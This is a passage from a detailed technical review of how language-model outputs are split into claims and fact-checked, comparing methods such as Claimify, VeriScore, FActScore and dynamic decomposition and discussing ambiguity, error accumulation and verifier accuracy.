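This rule makes an unresolved pronoun particularly risky. In the paper's example, a news article reports that council member David Hsu voted against a transit plan and that Mayor Lena Ortiz said it would shorten commutes. Suppose a correct summary contains the claim "He opposed the plan", meaning Hsu. The passage about Hsu might support it with a probability of 0.80, while the passage about Ortiz might contradict it with a probability of 0.86. The claim would score −0.06, and the summary would fail. If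 the claim named Hsu, the passage about Ortiz would no longer contradict it. Dividing up the document causes the same problem in the passages, since one may contain "she" without the name.

Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that HallDetect's main weakness is pronouns separated from their antecedents, which lead to false contradictions. On news summaries, HallDetect found 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which language model extracted the claims. The same entailment model found only 52% when it compared each whole summary with the whole article. But between 36% and 42% of the summaries that HallDetect flagged were faithful, compared with 17% for the simpler check. On summaries of dialogue, almost four out of five flags were false alarms. The strict scoring rule probably caused many of the false alarms, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not count how many came from unresolved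 pronouns.

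## Claimify: leaving out sentences whose meaning cannot be settled

SAFE and the molecular prompt both rewrite a claim even if the response never makes clear which prize or policy the claim refers to. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, instead leaves out a sentence if the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning, so the sentence goes unchecked.

### From a sentence to claims

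Claimify takes the user's question and the response, and works in four steps:

1. Sentence and context: a program splits the response into sentences and attaches the surrounding text to each one.
2. Selection: a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything a checker could verify, and removes the rest. In a sentence about a neutron star, it kept the figure of 600 rotations per second and deleted "mind blowing".
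3. Disambiguation: the model looks for words or constructions with more than one possible meaning. If the question and context settle the meaning, it rewrites the sentence. If they don't, it drops the sentence.
4. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into claims that stand alone.

In the experiments, the model ran the second and third steps three times each for every sentence, and the sentence had to pass each step at least twice. The disambiguation step saw the five preceding sentences but none of the following ones. A name that appears six sentences earlier therefore can't help to identify "she" unless the question also contains it. Metropolitansky and Larson expect a longer context to help, especially with long lists, where the introductory sentence may be more than five sentences back.

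### Ambiguous words and ambiguous grammar

Claimify looks for two kinds of ambiguity. One is referential ambiguity, where it is unclear what a word or phrase refers to. This includes unresolved pronouns and descriptions, and dates such as "next year".

A sentence is structurally ambiguous when its grammar allows more than one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". Either AI advanced both fields at both companies, or it advanced energy at A and agriculture at B. A coreference program would not help here, because there is nothing for it to replace.

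The context settles a sentence's meaning if a group of readers would probably agree on that meaning. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, most readers would choose the second reading. If it only describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", readers have no basis for choosing.

No readers take part, so the language model has to predict whether they would agree. Shore and colleagues found that GPT-4o was bad at a similar task. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity and left that to future work.

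Claimify doesn't count vague wording or incomplete names as ambiguity, so a sentence about "the early days" of a company can pass. The model completes a partial name from the context if possible and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It must not use outside knowledge. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise the molecular prompt for relying on a model's stored knowledge, which may be wrong. But without outside knowledge, Claimify can't detect that there were two Dick Hanleys, so it would probably accept a biography that mixes them up.

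### One unclear phrase is enough

Claimify drops a whole sentence if any ambiguity remains, even if other parts of it are clear. Microsoft Research's *Claimify*, a March 2025 blog post, gives an example from GPT-4o's overview of emerging markets. According to the overview, the U.N. found that contaminated water had made many residents ill after a flood in Derna, Libya, "highlighting the need for improved water management".

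Claimify used the context to identify which water and which residents the sentence referred to. But it could not determine whether the U.N. had drawn the lesson about water management or the writer had added it. It therefore dropped the whole sentence, including the statement about illness, which a checker could have verified.

The selection step might have prevented this by deleting the comment about water management, which would have removed the ambiguity. In a sentence about Islamic calligraphy, that step deleted the closing comment that the styles reflected "the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization" and kept the facts.

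Metropolitansky and Larson print six sentences that Claimify dropped, all of them structurally ambiguous. Only one, a forecast that solar power could dominate the American grid "as early as 10 years from now", also has an unclear reference, because the response doesn't indicate the current year. None of the six contains an unresolved pronoun. They aren't a random sample, but they suggest that Claimify may drop more sentences because of ambiguous grammar than because of unresolved pronouns.

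### Brackets for added context

Claimify can add inferred context in square brackets. Suppose a user asks for an overview of celebrities' views on the Middle East, and the response contains "John has called for peace". Claimify may turn this into "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Inferred words are less reliable than the response's own, and the brackets let a reader see which words were inferred. DnD returns two versions of each claim, while Claimify's brackets combine both in one sentence.

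However, the brackets don't mark everything the program adds. In the prompt's examples, the disambiguation step inserts names without brackets, so a wrong name in place of "she" would look like part of the response. Microsoft Research also prints the claim "There was catastrophic flooding in Derna, Libya" without brackets, although the sentence it comes from doesn't mention Derna.

The same output contains a sentence that Claimify arguably should have dropped: "Countries like Afghanistan and Sudan have experienced similar challenges to those of Libya." The response doesn't specify which challenges. Claimify extracted six claims from this sentence, including "Afghanistan has experienced challenges related to contaminated water", but readers could easily disagree about whether the sentence meant that. The mention of contaminated water comes from the sentence about the U.N. that Claimify had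 dropped, so a checker would look into contaminated water in Afghanistan and Sudan but not in Libya.

### Comparing the verdicts with and without context

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people are inconsistent when they judge whether a claim meets Choi and colleagues' definition of decontextualization. They propose instead that missing context should matter only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim.

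To test a claim, a language model writes a full version that includes as much context from the response as possible. The full version must entail the original claim. The program then searches for evidence for the original and the full version separately, and a verifier decides whether the evidence supports each one. "Not supported" covers both contrary evidence and a lack of evidence. The last column gives the share of Claimify's claims with each of the seven possible outcomes when the program searched with Google.

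| | Claim supported by its evidence | Full version supported by its evidence | Claim's evidence also supports the full version | Counts as | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no context was missing | – | – | success | 16.3% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | success | 47.6% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | failure | 7.9% |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | success | 5.8% |
| 5 | yes | no | no | failure | 6.5% |
| 6 | no | yes | – | failure | 5.0% |
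| 7 | no | no | – | success | 10.8% |

Outcome 4 counts as a success even though the verdicts differ, because searching with the shorter claim found evidence that supports both versions. The added context only made the search worse.

In an invented example of outcome 6, a response describes how John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with Jane Doe's free-market views on her podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", names its subject and looks self-contained. But a search may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, so the verifier rejects the claim. The full version adds the podcast and its topic, and the verifier accepts that version if a search finds the episode. The missing context becomes apparent only when the two verdicts differ.

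Conversely, a claim can look incomplete and still be good enough. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The claim doesn't name the court, but only the U.S. Supreme Court fits the description.

The earlier example "Miller has been described as an architect" leads to outcome 3. The full version restores the mention of immigration policies, so searching for it finds Stephen Miller instead of the building designer. Both versions get the verdict "supported", so comparing only the verdicts would miss the mistake. The third check catches it, because evidence about a building designer doesn't support a claim about immigration policy. Metropolitansky and Larson consider this outcome a problem wherever the reasons for a verdict matter. They certainly matter if the checker shows its sources to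 the user.

The test can also count a good claim as a failure. In the Blackpink album example, the claim about the release date may be true and self-contained. But if the full version includes the false word "compilation", the verifier rejects that version, and the result is outcome 5.

Outcome 7 has the opposite fault, because it can count an unclear claim as a success. "She founded the company in 1987" can't be checked without a name. But if the founder is so obscure that a search for the full version also finds nothing, the two verdicts match and the test counts the claim as a success. About a tenth of Claimify's claims had this outcome, and the test can't show how many were clear enough to check.

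### Results on BingCheck

Metropolitansky and Larson used BingCheck, a dataset of 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot formerly called Bing Chat. Copilot based its answers on web searches, so evidence for many of the claims should be online.

Three people, including one of the two researchers who designed Claimify, labelled 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a verifiable fact. After some practice, two people labelled each sentence independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Claimify researcher settled the disagreements.

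Claimify was compared with SAFE, DnD and VeriScore. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. It uses a single prompt that asks the model to decide whether a sentence contains any, split the sentence into claims, and make each claim understandable on its own. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without facts, and they extracted claims from more than 96% of sentences, although only 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a verifiable fact.

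All four methods ran on GPT-4o and produced 73,229 distinct claims in total. To measure coverage, a model split each sentence into pieces of information and labeled each piece as verifiable or not. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains three pieces. A good set of claims covers the stars and the stripes but leaves out "iconic".

| Method | Distinct claims | Entailed by the response | Verifiable information covered | Unverifiable information left out | Success in the verdict test (Google) |
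|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |

Claimify struck the best balance between including verifiable information and leaving out opinions and generalities. VeriScore missed almost half of what a checker could verify, while DnD and SAFE included most of the opinions and generalities. About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the response, so a verdict on such a claim may not apply to the response.

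The methods' scores were much closer together in the verdict test. Claimify led by about two points with Google. With Bing, it scored 80.5% to VeriScore's 79.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Every method failed on roughly a fifth of its claims.

In an earlier version of the paper, Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledged that they had tested only GPT-4o. They later added Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, and Claimify's large lead over VeriScore in coverage disappeared:

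| Model | Claimify, coverage (macro-F1) | VeriScore, coverage (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 62.5 |
| Mistral Large | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.7 | 76.6 |

Metropolitansky and Larson correctly write that Claimify had the highest coverage scores with every model, but its lead was 0.1 points with two of the three. Claimify kept a small lead over VeriScore in the verdict test (1.1 to 2.3 points with Bing).

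### Most of the gain came from selection

Metropolitansky and Larson also ran Claimify with GPT-4o without some of its steps. The last column gives the results with Bing.

| Version | Entailed | Coverage (macro-F1) | Success in the verdict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 99.0% | 83.7 | 80.5% |
| Without selection | 98.0% | 54.4 | 81.1% |
| Without disambiguation | 98.3% | 75.9 | 80.9% |

Removing the selection step worsened coverage the most, so most of Claimify's advantage in coverage comes from discarding opinions and generalities. Removing the disambiguation step made no significant difference in the verdict test, although that step is supposed to settle what each claim means.

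One explanation is that the verdict test leaves out claims that the response doesn't entail, and a claim that names the wrong person is usually one of these. The benefit of disambiguation should therefore appear in the entailment results, where 1.0% of claims were faulty with disambiguation and 1.7% without it, a difference of roughly 90 claims in 12,400. Disambiguation also raised coverage by almost eight points, possibly because a clarified sentence is easier to split completely.

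### GPT-4o as extractor and judge

In the main experiments, GPT-4o both extracted and judged the claims for all four methods, so any bias towards its own output would not necessarily favour Claimify. The judging instructions are a more likely source of bias, because Metropolitansky and Larson wrote both those instructions and Claimify's prompts.

Both sets of instructions require a claim to preserve who said something. If a sentence reports that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the claim must also attribute this to John. The rule is sensible, but methods that other researchers designed without it in mind will lose points.

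Metropolitansky and Larson checked three parts of the evaluation by hand:

- They labelled 80 claims as entailed or not, and the model disagreed with them on five.
- They found that the model had split 76 of 80 sentences into pieces correctly. For these sentences, they agreed with 97% of its 806 judgements about coverage.
- They found 76 of 80 outputs valid when they reviewed the full versions for the verdict test.

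One of the five disagreements involved a wrongly resolved reference. A response listed eight medical advances and said under "digital health" that "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable. The phrase referred to telemedicine and similar tools, but the extracted claim applied the statement to all eight advances, including brain mapping. The judge accepted this claim, so some of the entailment scores may not reflect the errors that disambiguation is meant to prevent.

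Metropolitansky and Larson produced the verdicts with an adapted version of SAFE's prompt, whose verdicts had agreed well with those of human annotators in earlier work. The human checks suggest the judge was usually right, but each covered only 80 cases, too few to establish whether a two-point lead in the verdict test is real.

### What dropping sentences costs

Claimify dropped 3.2% of sentences as ambiguous with GPT-4o, 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 5.4% with Mistral Large. All three models were given the same sentences, so they apply the readers' test differently. With GPT-4o, Claimify dropped about 208 sentences, which is one for every two answers and about 5% of the sentences that passed selection.

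The coverage scores don't include this loss. Metropolitansky and Larson left the dropped sentences out of the calculation because they couldn't know whether the last step would have extracted any claims from them. They also left out fragments such as headings and source references, and many of the dropped sentences seem to have been fragments too. On the published figures, only about 70 complete sentences were left out because of ambiguity. Counting them all as failures would lower the share of factual sentences that Claimify recognised from 93.9% to about 92%.

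The average loss is therefore small, but dropping a sentence can badly distort the score of a single response. Suppose three of a response's twelve claims are false, so its factual precision is 75%. If all three come from one ambiguous sentence, Claimify drops them and the precision rises to 9/9, or 100%. A developer who trained a model to do well on this score might therefore reward ambiguous sentences. Song and colleagues' second number, which falls when a response has too few supported claims, would only partly offset this.

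A response that is merely vague mostly avoids fact-checking because Claimify drops its sentences at the selection step. With GPT-4o, Claimify extracted no claims from 42% of the sentences, but it left out only about 3% of all sentences because of ambiguity. Most of the others contain advice, opinions or introductions to a list, so little is lost. But the selection step also dropped the statement that many archaeological discoveries this century have changed our understanding of history, because the statement didn't specify which discoveries.

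Metropolitansky and Larson don't answer the objection that unclear sentences escape scrutiny. In the blog post, Microsoft Research defends the rule by arguing that a system should flag an ambiguity instead of picking a reading arbitrarily. Metropolitansky and Larson come closest to discussing the rule's drawback in the paper's passage on missing dates. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" doesn't specify a period, but Claimify may keep it because no phrase in it has two meanings. They write that dropping every such sentence would severely limit the usefulness of claim extraction. They also recommend human oversight where mistakes could have serious consequences.

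Claimify labels the sentences it drops, so a checker could list them next to the score or pass them to a person. It drops one sentence for every two answers, so this would take little work.

Other researchers have used similar rules. The extraction prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, forbids extracting a claim from a statement that has several plausible meanings if the summary doesn't make clear which is right. This rule applies to statements rather than whole sentences, so it should keep the clear half of a sentence like the U.N. example. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) applies Claimify's stricter rule to social media posts, with only two sentences of context on either side. Under that rule, a post that consists of one ambiguous sentence yields no claims to check.

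A checker could also keep an ambiguous sentence and test each reading. The verdict test implies that an ambiguity matters only if the readings lead to different verdicts. In the Marie Curie example, the verdict on "Eight years later she won the prize again" depends on the reading, so there is a good case for dropping the sentence. But if the response said "ten years later", the sentence would be false on both readings, because Curie won neither prize in 1913. Claimify might still drop it, since it decides before any evidence is gathered.

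## Whether splitting a text makes the verdicts more accurate

A checker can also ask the verifier for a single verdict on the whole text. This avoids the splitter's mistakes and keeps the verifier's own mistakes from accumulating across claims. If a response passes only when all its claims pass, each extra claim, even a perfectly worded one, gives the verifier another chance to reject something true.

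If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, each independently of the others, a correct response with ten claims has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing.

| Claims in a correct response | Passes if 5% of true claims are rejected | Passes if 1% are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |

Real errors are not independent, because a missing web page or an unresolved "he" can make several claims in one response fail together. The same number of errors then affects fewer responses. If errors always occurred together, 95% of correct responses would pass, however many claims they had.

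The strict rule does catch more false responses. Suppose one of the ten claims is false and the verifier detects 80% of false claims. The rule will reject the response 87% of the time, because the response also fails if the verifier wrongly rejects any of the nine true claims. In about one in twelve of the rejected responses, the verifier has missed the false claim and rejected only true ones.

Factual precision doesn't have this problem. A verifier that rejects 5% of true claims gives correct responses an average precision of 95%, whether they contain ten claims or a hundred. The harmonic mean falls in between. If nine claims score 0.9 and the verifier wrongly gives the tenth 0.3, the mean is 0.75 and the response passes. If the tenth gets 0.05, the mean is 0.33 and the response fails.

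### Three splitters and three verifiers

Early tests of splitting gave conflicting results. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which splitting helped a general entailment model. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used the same data and splitting method to test other models, including their own MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents. They found no consistent benefit and concluded that splitting wasn't necessary. In a third study, splitting made ChatGPT's verdicts more accurate and GPT-4's less accurate.

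To find out why, Hu and colleagues combined three splitters with three verifiers. The table shows balanced accuracy, in per cent, on 382 Wikipedia claims and 184 ChatGPT answers.

| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
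| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. FActScore's splitter fits that pattern. It raised the score of AlignScore, the weakest verifier, by two points and lowered that of the strongest verifier on each set of texts by seven to nine. VeriScore's splitter doesn't fit, since AlignScore did worse with it and GPT-4o-mini did better. A difference of two points on 184 answers could be chance.

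On ChatGPT's answers, FActScore's splitter raised MiniCheck's F1 score from 48.1 to 67.5 but slightly lowered its balanced accuracy. Splitting changed which mistakes MiniCheck made without making it better at telling supported answers from unsupported ones, so reporting only the F1 score would make splitting look much more helpful than it was.

### Longer texts gain more

Splitting should help more with long texts, because the verifier has more to keep track of. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 55.5% on the unsplit texts and 55.6% to 56.5% on the split ones, so splitting no longer lowered accuracy. But each longer text kept the original claim's label. If that label was "supported" and an added sentence had no support, a verifier that correctly called the longer text "unsupported" would be marked wrong.

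Their next test had better labels. They combined one to nine checked sentences from answers by Microsoft Copilot, and labelled a combination unsupported if the evidence refuted any sentence in it. GPT-4o then had to split each text into an exact number of claims. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Number of claims | One sentence | Five sentences | Nine sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not split) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
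| 3 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Splitting a text of one sentence only made the verdicts less accurate. For texts of five sentences, splitting into three or four claims worked best, and even nine claims worked better than not splitting. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting a text into no more claims than it has sentences, which gives far coarser claims than FActScore's atomic facts.

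They explain the pattern with a simple model:

accuracy without splitting = *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(part) × (1 − *E*)

*A*(whole) is the verifier's accuracy on the full text, and *A*(part) is its accuracy on the shorter claims. The chance that one search goes wrong is *e*. *E* combines the errors from searching for every claim with the splitter's mistakes.

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 20%. If a weak verifier judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of short claims correctly, splitting raises its accuracy from 57% to 64%. If a strong one judges 85% of whole texts and 90% of short claims correctly, splitting lowers its accuracy from 81% to 72%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*, so the model is a plausible explanation for the results, but a developer can't use it to decide in advance whether to split.

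### Repairing the splits

Hu and colleagues sorted the splitting faults that had led to wrong verdicts into four types:

- **Omission:** the claims leave out a key detail, or a link such as "because" or "unlike".
- **Ambiguity:** a claim contains an unresolved pronoun, a vague description or part of a name.
- **Over-decomposition:** the splitter repeats itself or breaks simple facts into fragments.
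- **Altered meaning:** a claim adds or changes something.

GPT-4o then checked a larger sample for these faults. FActScore's splitter produced far more fragments and repetitions, while VeriScore's more often left out context. With FActScore's splitter, ambiguity was more common in short claims than in full responses. A short claim has little left to split, so the splitter starts separating words from the context that makes them clear.

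GPT-4o's comments also served as instructions for a second attempt at splitting. On ChatGPT's answers, the second attempt raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's splitter from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit answers. Accuracy with VeriScore's splitter rose only one point, because there were fewer errors to fix. On political claims from ClaimDecomp, accuracy rose by no more than about half a point with either splitter.

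This is good evidence that a bad split can cause wrong verdicts. It doesn't show how many of those errors came from unresolved references, because the second attempt dealt with all four faults at once. FActScore's splitter produced so many repetitions that removing them may account for much of its gain.

### Learning how finely to split

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, let the verifier decide how finely to split. They measure the size of a claim by its atomicity:

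atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. Lu and colleagues report that each verifier is most confident at a particular atomicity. Llama 3 8B with retrieved evidence was most confident on claims with one fact, while a small T5 model was most confident on claims with four. T5's peak hardly matters, though, since its confidence stayed between about 0.536 and 0.538 at every level.

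Their method, dynamic decomposition, works in rounds:

1. A small trained program looks at the current list of claims and decides whether to split the next one.
2. If it decides to split, a language model divides the claim in two.
3. The verifier judges the new claims. During training, the program earns a reward if the verifier is more confident about them than about the original.
4. The process repeats until the program decides to leave every remaining claim as it is.

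Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities that the verifier assigns to "True" and "False". Lu and colleagues use it because nobody has labelled the newly created claims. It correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88) in their data, but a verifier can still have high confidence in a wrong verdict.

They report that accuracy rose by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure holds only for claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. These are the results with retrieved evidence, compared with four other ways of splitting:

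| Claims | Other splitters | Dynamic decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, two facts each | 0.232 to 0.680 | 0.753 |
| PerplexityAI, four facts each | 0.406 to 0.601 | 0.664 |
| ChatGPT, two facts each | 0.635 to 0.815 | 0.758 |
| ChatGPT, four facts each | 0.809 to 0.887 | 0.652 |

In Lu and colleagues' results, accuracy on ChatGPT's claims was about 0.11 lower than with the other splitters, averaged over the three ways they prompted the verifier. They nevertheless describe this as a negligible gain rather than a loss.

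Accumulated errors probably explain both results, because Lu and colleagues count a claim as true only if all its parts pass. When the verifier had no retrieved evidence, most of the other splitters scored exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 0.392 on PerplexityAI's. A verifier that rejected everything would produce these scores if 83.5% of the first set and 39.2% of the second were false. Dynamic decomposition seems to accept more claims, which raises accuracy when most of them are true and lowers it when most are false.

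A later test in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Dynamic decomposition produced only 1.66 claims per text. On Copilot's long answers, it led to the right verdict for 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

### A trained splitter

Magomere and colleagues train the splitter itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each sentence, it finds the part that can be checked, rewrites that part to stand alone, notes links such as cause or attribution, and then writes the claims. It can also flag sentences that it can't make stand alone, much as Claimify does.

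The model first learned from about 13,700 examples by a Llama model fifty times its size. It then practised on its own, with rewards for correct formatting, for splits that led MiniCheck to the right verdict, and for claims that met a checklist. The checklist requires explicit references and forbids unsupported additions. These are the averages over six test sets:

| Splitter | Macro-F1 | Claims per text |
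|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 8B | 71.75 | 8.1 |
| The same prompt, untrained Llama 70B | 71.30 | 8.2 |
| The same prompt, untrained Llama 405B | 71.07 | 8.7 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 69.76 | 8.3 |
| The same prompt, untrained Llama 8B | 69.17 | 7.8 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 65.91 | 1.7 |
| FActScore's prompt | 65.51 | 22.9 |

Magomere and colleagues ran dynamic decomposition with its original verifier, so the splitting may not be the only cause of its low score. The fairest comparison is between the trained and untrained 8B models. Training added 2.6 points, all from the four sets of biography claims, which have the same origin as the training claims. On the other two sets, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one (67.2 against 68.6 on ChatGPT's answers, and 59.2 against 60.0 on Copilot's).

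When the reward depended only on formatting and MiniCheck's verdicts, the model learned to split less, and its score on ChatGPT's answers fell to 64.9 or lower. Adding the checklist to the full training raised the score by 1.5 points on one set of biography claims and 1.1 on ChatGPT's answers. These gains suggest that better-worded claims help a little, but the checklist covers more than references.

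Their main results don't include a verifier that reads the unsplit text, so they show which splitter is best but not whether splitting helped. Hu and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison, though the two teams used different search services. On ChatGPT's answers, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 56.8% without splitting and 56.4% with the trained splitter, which gives no sign that splitting helped.

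### Evidence that matches each part

Akhter and colleagues suspect that splitting a claim often fails because the evidence isn't split too. If the verifier gets the same articles for every part of a claim, it still has to determine which passages are relevant to each part.

One study tested the effect of splitting on 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 parts. People then checked that each part made sense on its own, so unresolved references should have had little effect on the results. The evidence was news articles published within two days of the event. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

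Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, then judged the rumours under different conditions. The researchers left out rumours whose overall verdict was "unverified".

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with their correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Parts with their correct labels, matching evidence for each | 62.7 |
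| Parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.1 |
| Parts without labels, matching evidence for each | 54.9 |
| Parts with labels predicted by Qwen, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |
| Parts with labels predicted by Qwen, matching evidence for each | 59.6 |

With correct labels, splitting the rumour and matching evidence to each part raised the score by a statistically significant 6.3 points over checking the rumour whole. Repeating all the evidence for each part raised it by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only if the evidence fits each part and the labels are reliable.

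The second condition is very hard to meet. In the best set-up, the model was given the right verdict on every part and only had to combine them. Without those verdicts, matching evidence scored lower than no splitting in macro-F1, though slightly higher in balanced accuracy. One possible reason for the lower macro-F1 is that the model sees the selected sentences without the surrounding article, so it can't tell how the parts fit together.

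The last two rows are closer to real use, because Qwen had to predict the labels. With matching evidence, the score was about three points higher than for the whole rumour, but these rows come from a smaller test set and the score varied by nearly four points between runs. The matching evidence still came from people, whereas an automatic checker would have to find it.

Repeating the evidence worked less well on other data. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a fact-checking collection with six to ten sources per claim, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 75.5 to 68.8. It made about twenty correct verdicts wrong for every wrong one it fixed. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the score fell by about one point, which could be due to chance. Neither test included labels for the parts. In both, the repeated evidence also made the prompt much longer, which may have lowered the scores as much as the splitting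 did.

Akhter and colleagues base their case for abstaining on a comparison of Qwen with a smaller network that answered "unverified" more than twice as often. The final scores differed by only about one point depending on which model supplied the labels, and with matching evidence Qwen's labels did slightly better. Abstaining is sensible advice, but this experiment does little to support it.

Most decompose-then-verify systems already search for evidence separately for each claim, but whether the evidence fits the claim depends on the claim's wording. If a claim mentions only "the policy", the search may return good evidence about a different policy, and the verifier then checks a claim that the original answer didn't make.

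### Questions instead of statements

All these comparisons split texts into statements. Hu and colleagues say they did not test systems that turn claims into questions. The results from earlier cases don't show whether statements or questions work better. Min and colleagues checked each answer separately and got worse verdicts with questions. In Roy Dipta and Ferraro's tests, o4-mini read all the questions together and gave one verdict, and the questions usually helped.

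How the verifier uses the questions may matter more than whether they are phrased as questions or statements. If it answers ten questions separately and one wrong answer fails the text, errors accumulate just as they do with ten statements. If it reads all ten together as points to consider, a badly worded question can affect the verdict but doesn't automatically decide it. Accuracy mostly fell when Roy Dipta and Ferraro added a separate step to answer the questions, which fits this explanation.

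The kind of question also affects accuracy. Open questions are easier to misunderstand, but with yes/no questions and statements, the verifier can more easily copy the response's error.

### A fault that disappears in the average

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, counted splitting faults and measured how they affected the score. Their program checks a model's answers to veterinary questions, in which the model has quoted a source for its statements. The program divides an answer into segments of about one sentence and splits each segment into claims. The model that does the splitting also receives the preceding text back to the last heading, so it can usually resolve references such as "it" or "the drug".

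Kartáč and colleagues read 120 segments and found faults in 11. In five, the meaning had shifted slightly. Three needed further splitting, two contained an unresolved reference, and one had produced uninformative claims. The researchers corrected all 11 by hand and ran the check again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of the faulty segments changed by 0.07 on average, and three changed by more than 0.1. The average change across all 120 segments was 0.006.

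The effect is small partly because the verifier receives the quoted passages along with the claim, so an unclear reference can't lead to a search for the wrong drug. Such references would probably cause more errors in a checker that searches the web. The sample also contained only two unresolved references, too few to estimate how much they usually reduce accuracy.

An average can also conceal a serious mistake. VetScore gives each claim a harm rating from 1 to 5, according to what could happen if a vet acted on it and it was wrong. The score is the share of this potential harm that the sources support:

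score = Σ *w*ᵖ for supported claims ÷ Σ *w*ᵖ for all claims

Here *w* is the harm rating and *p* is 2.426, so a claim rated 5 counts about nine times as much as one rated 2.

Suppose a segment contains a drug dose, rated 5, and three facts about how the drug works, each rated 2. All four are correct, but the splitter leaves the drug's name out of the claim about the dose, so the verifier rejects that claim. The segment's score falls from 1.00 to about 0.25. If the other 119 segments are unaffected, the average changes by 0.006, the same as in Kartáč and colleagues' audit.

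The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the answer gives the wrong dose for this drug and the quoted passage gives that dose for a different drug, the verifier may accept "The recommended dose is 2 mg/kg". The segment then scores 1.00 when it should score about 0.25, and the vet gets no warning. Either mistake is negligible in a comparison of two language models over thousands of segments, but the dose may be the only verdict that matters to a vet about to treat a dog.

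### What the verifier does with small differences

Medical guidelines contain many exact limits, so a small change of wording can make a true claim false. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a checker on 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into claims, compared each with five passages from the guidelines, and marked it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search methods.

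They then examined all 606 refutations from the first round of checking:

| What the audit found | Refutations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim was right and the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was right according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A developer who trusted the verifier would have reported about twice as many false claims as there were. Masimov and colleagues write that most refutations concern claims whose wording had changed a threshold or scope, and they mention that splitting can create an apparent contradiction. Their audit doesn't show that splitting caused these changes, because it has no category for splitting faults and GPT-5.4 may have written the wrong threshold in the first place.

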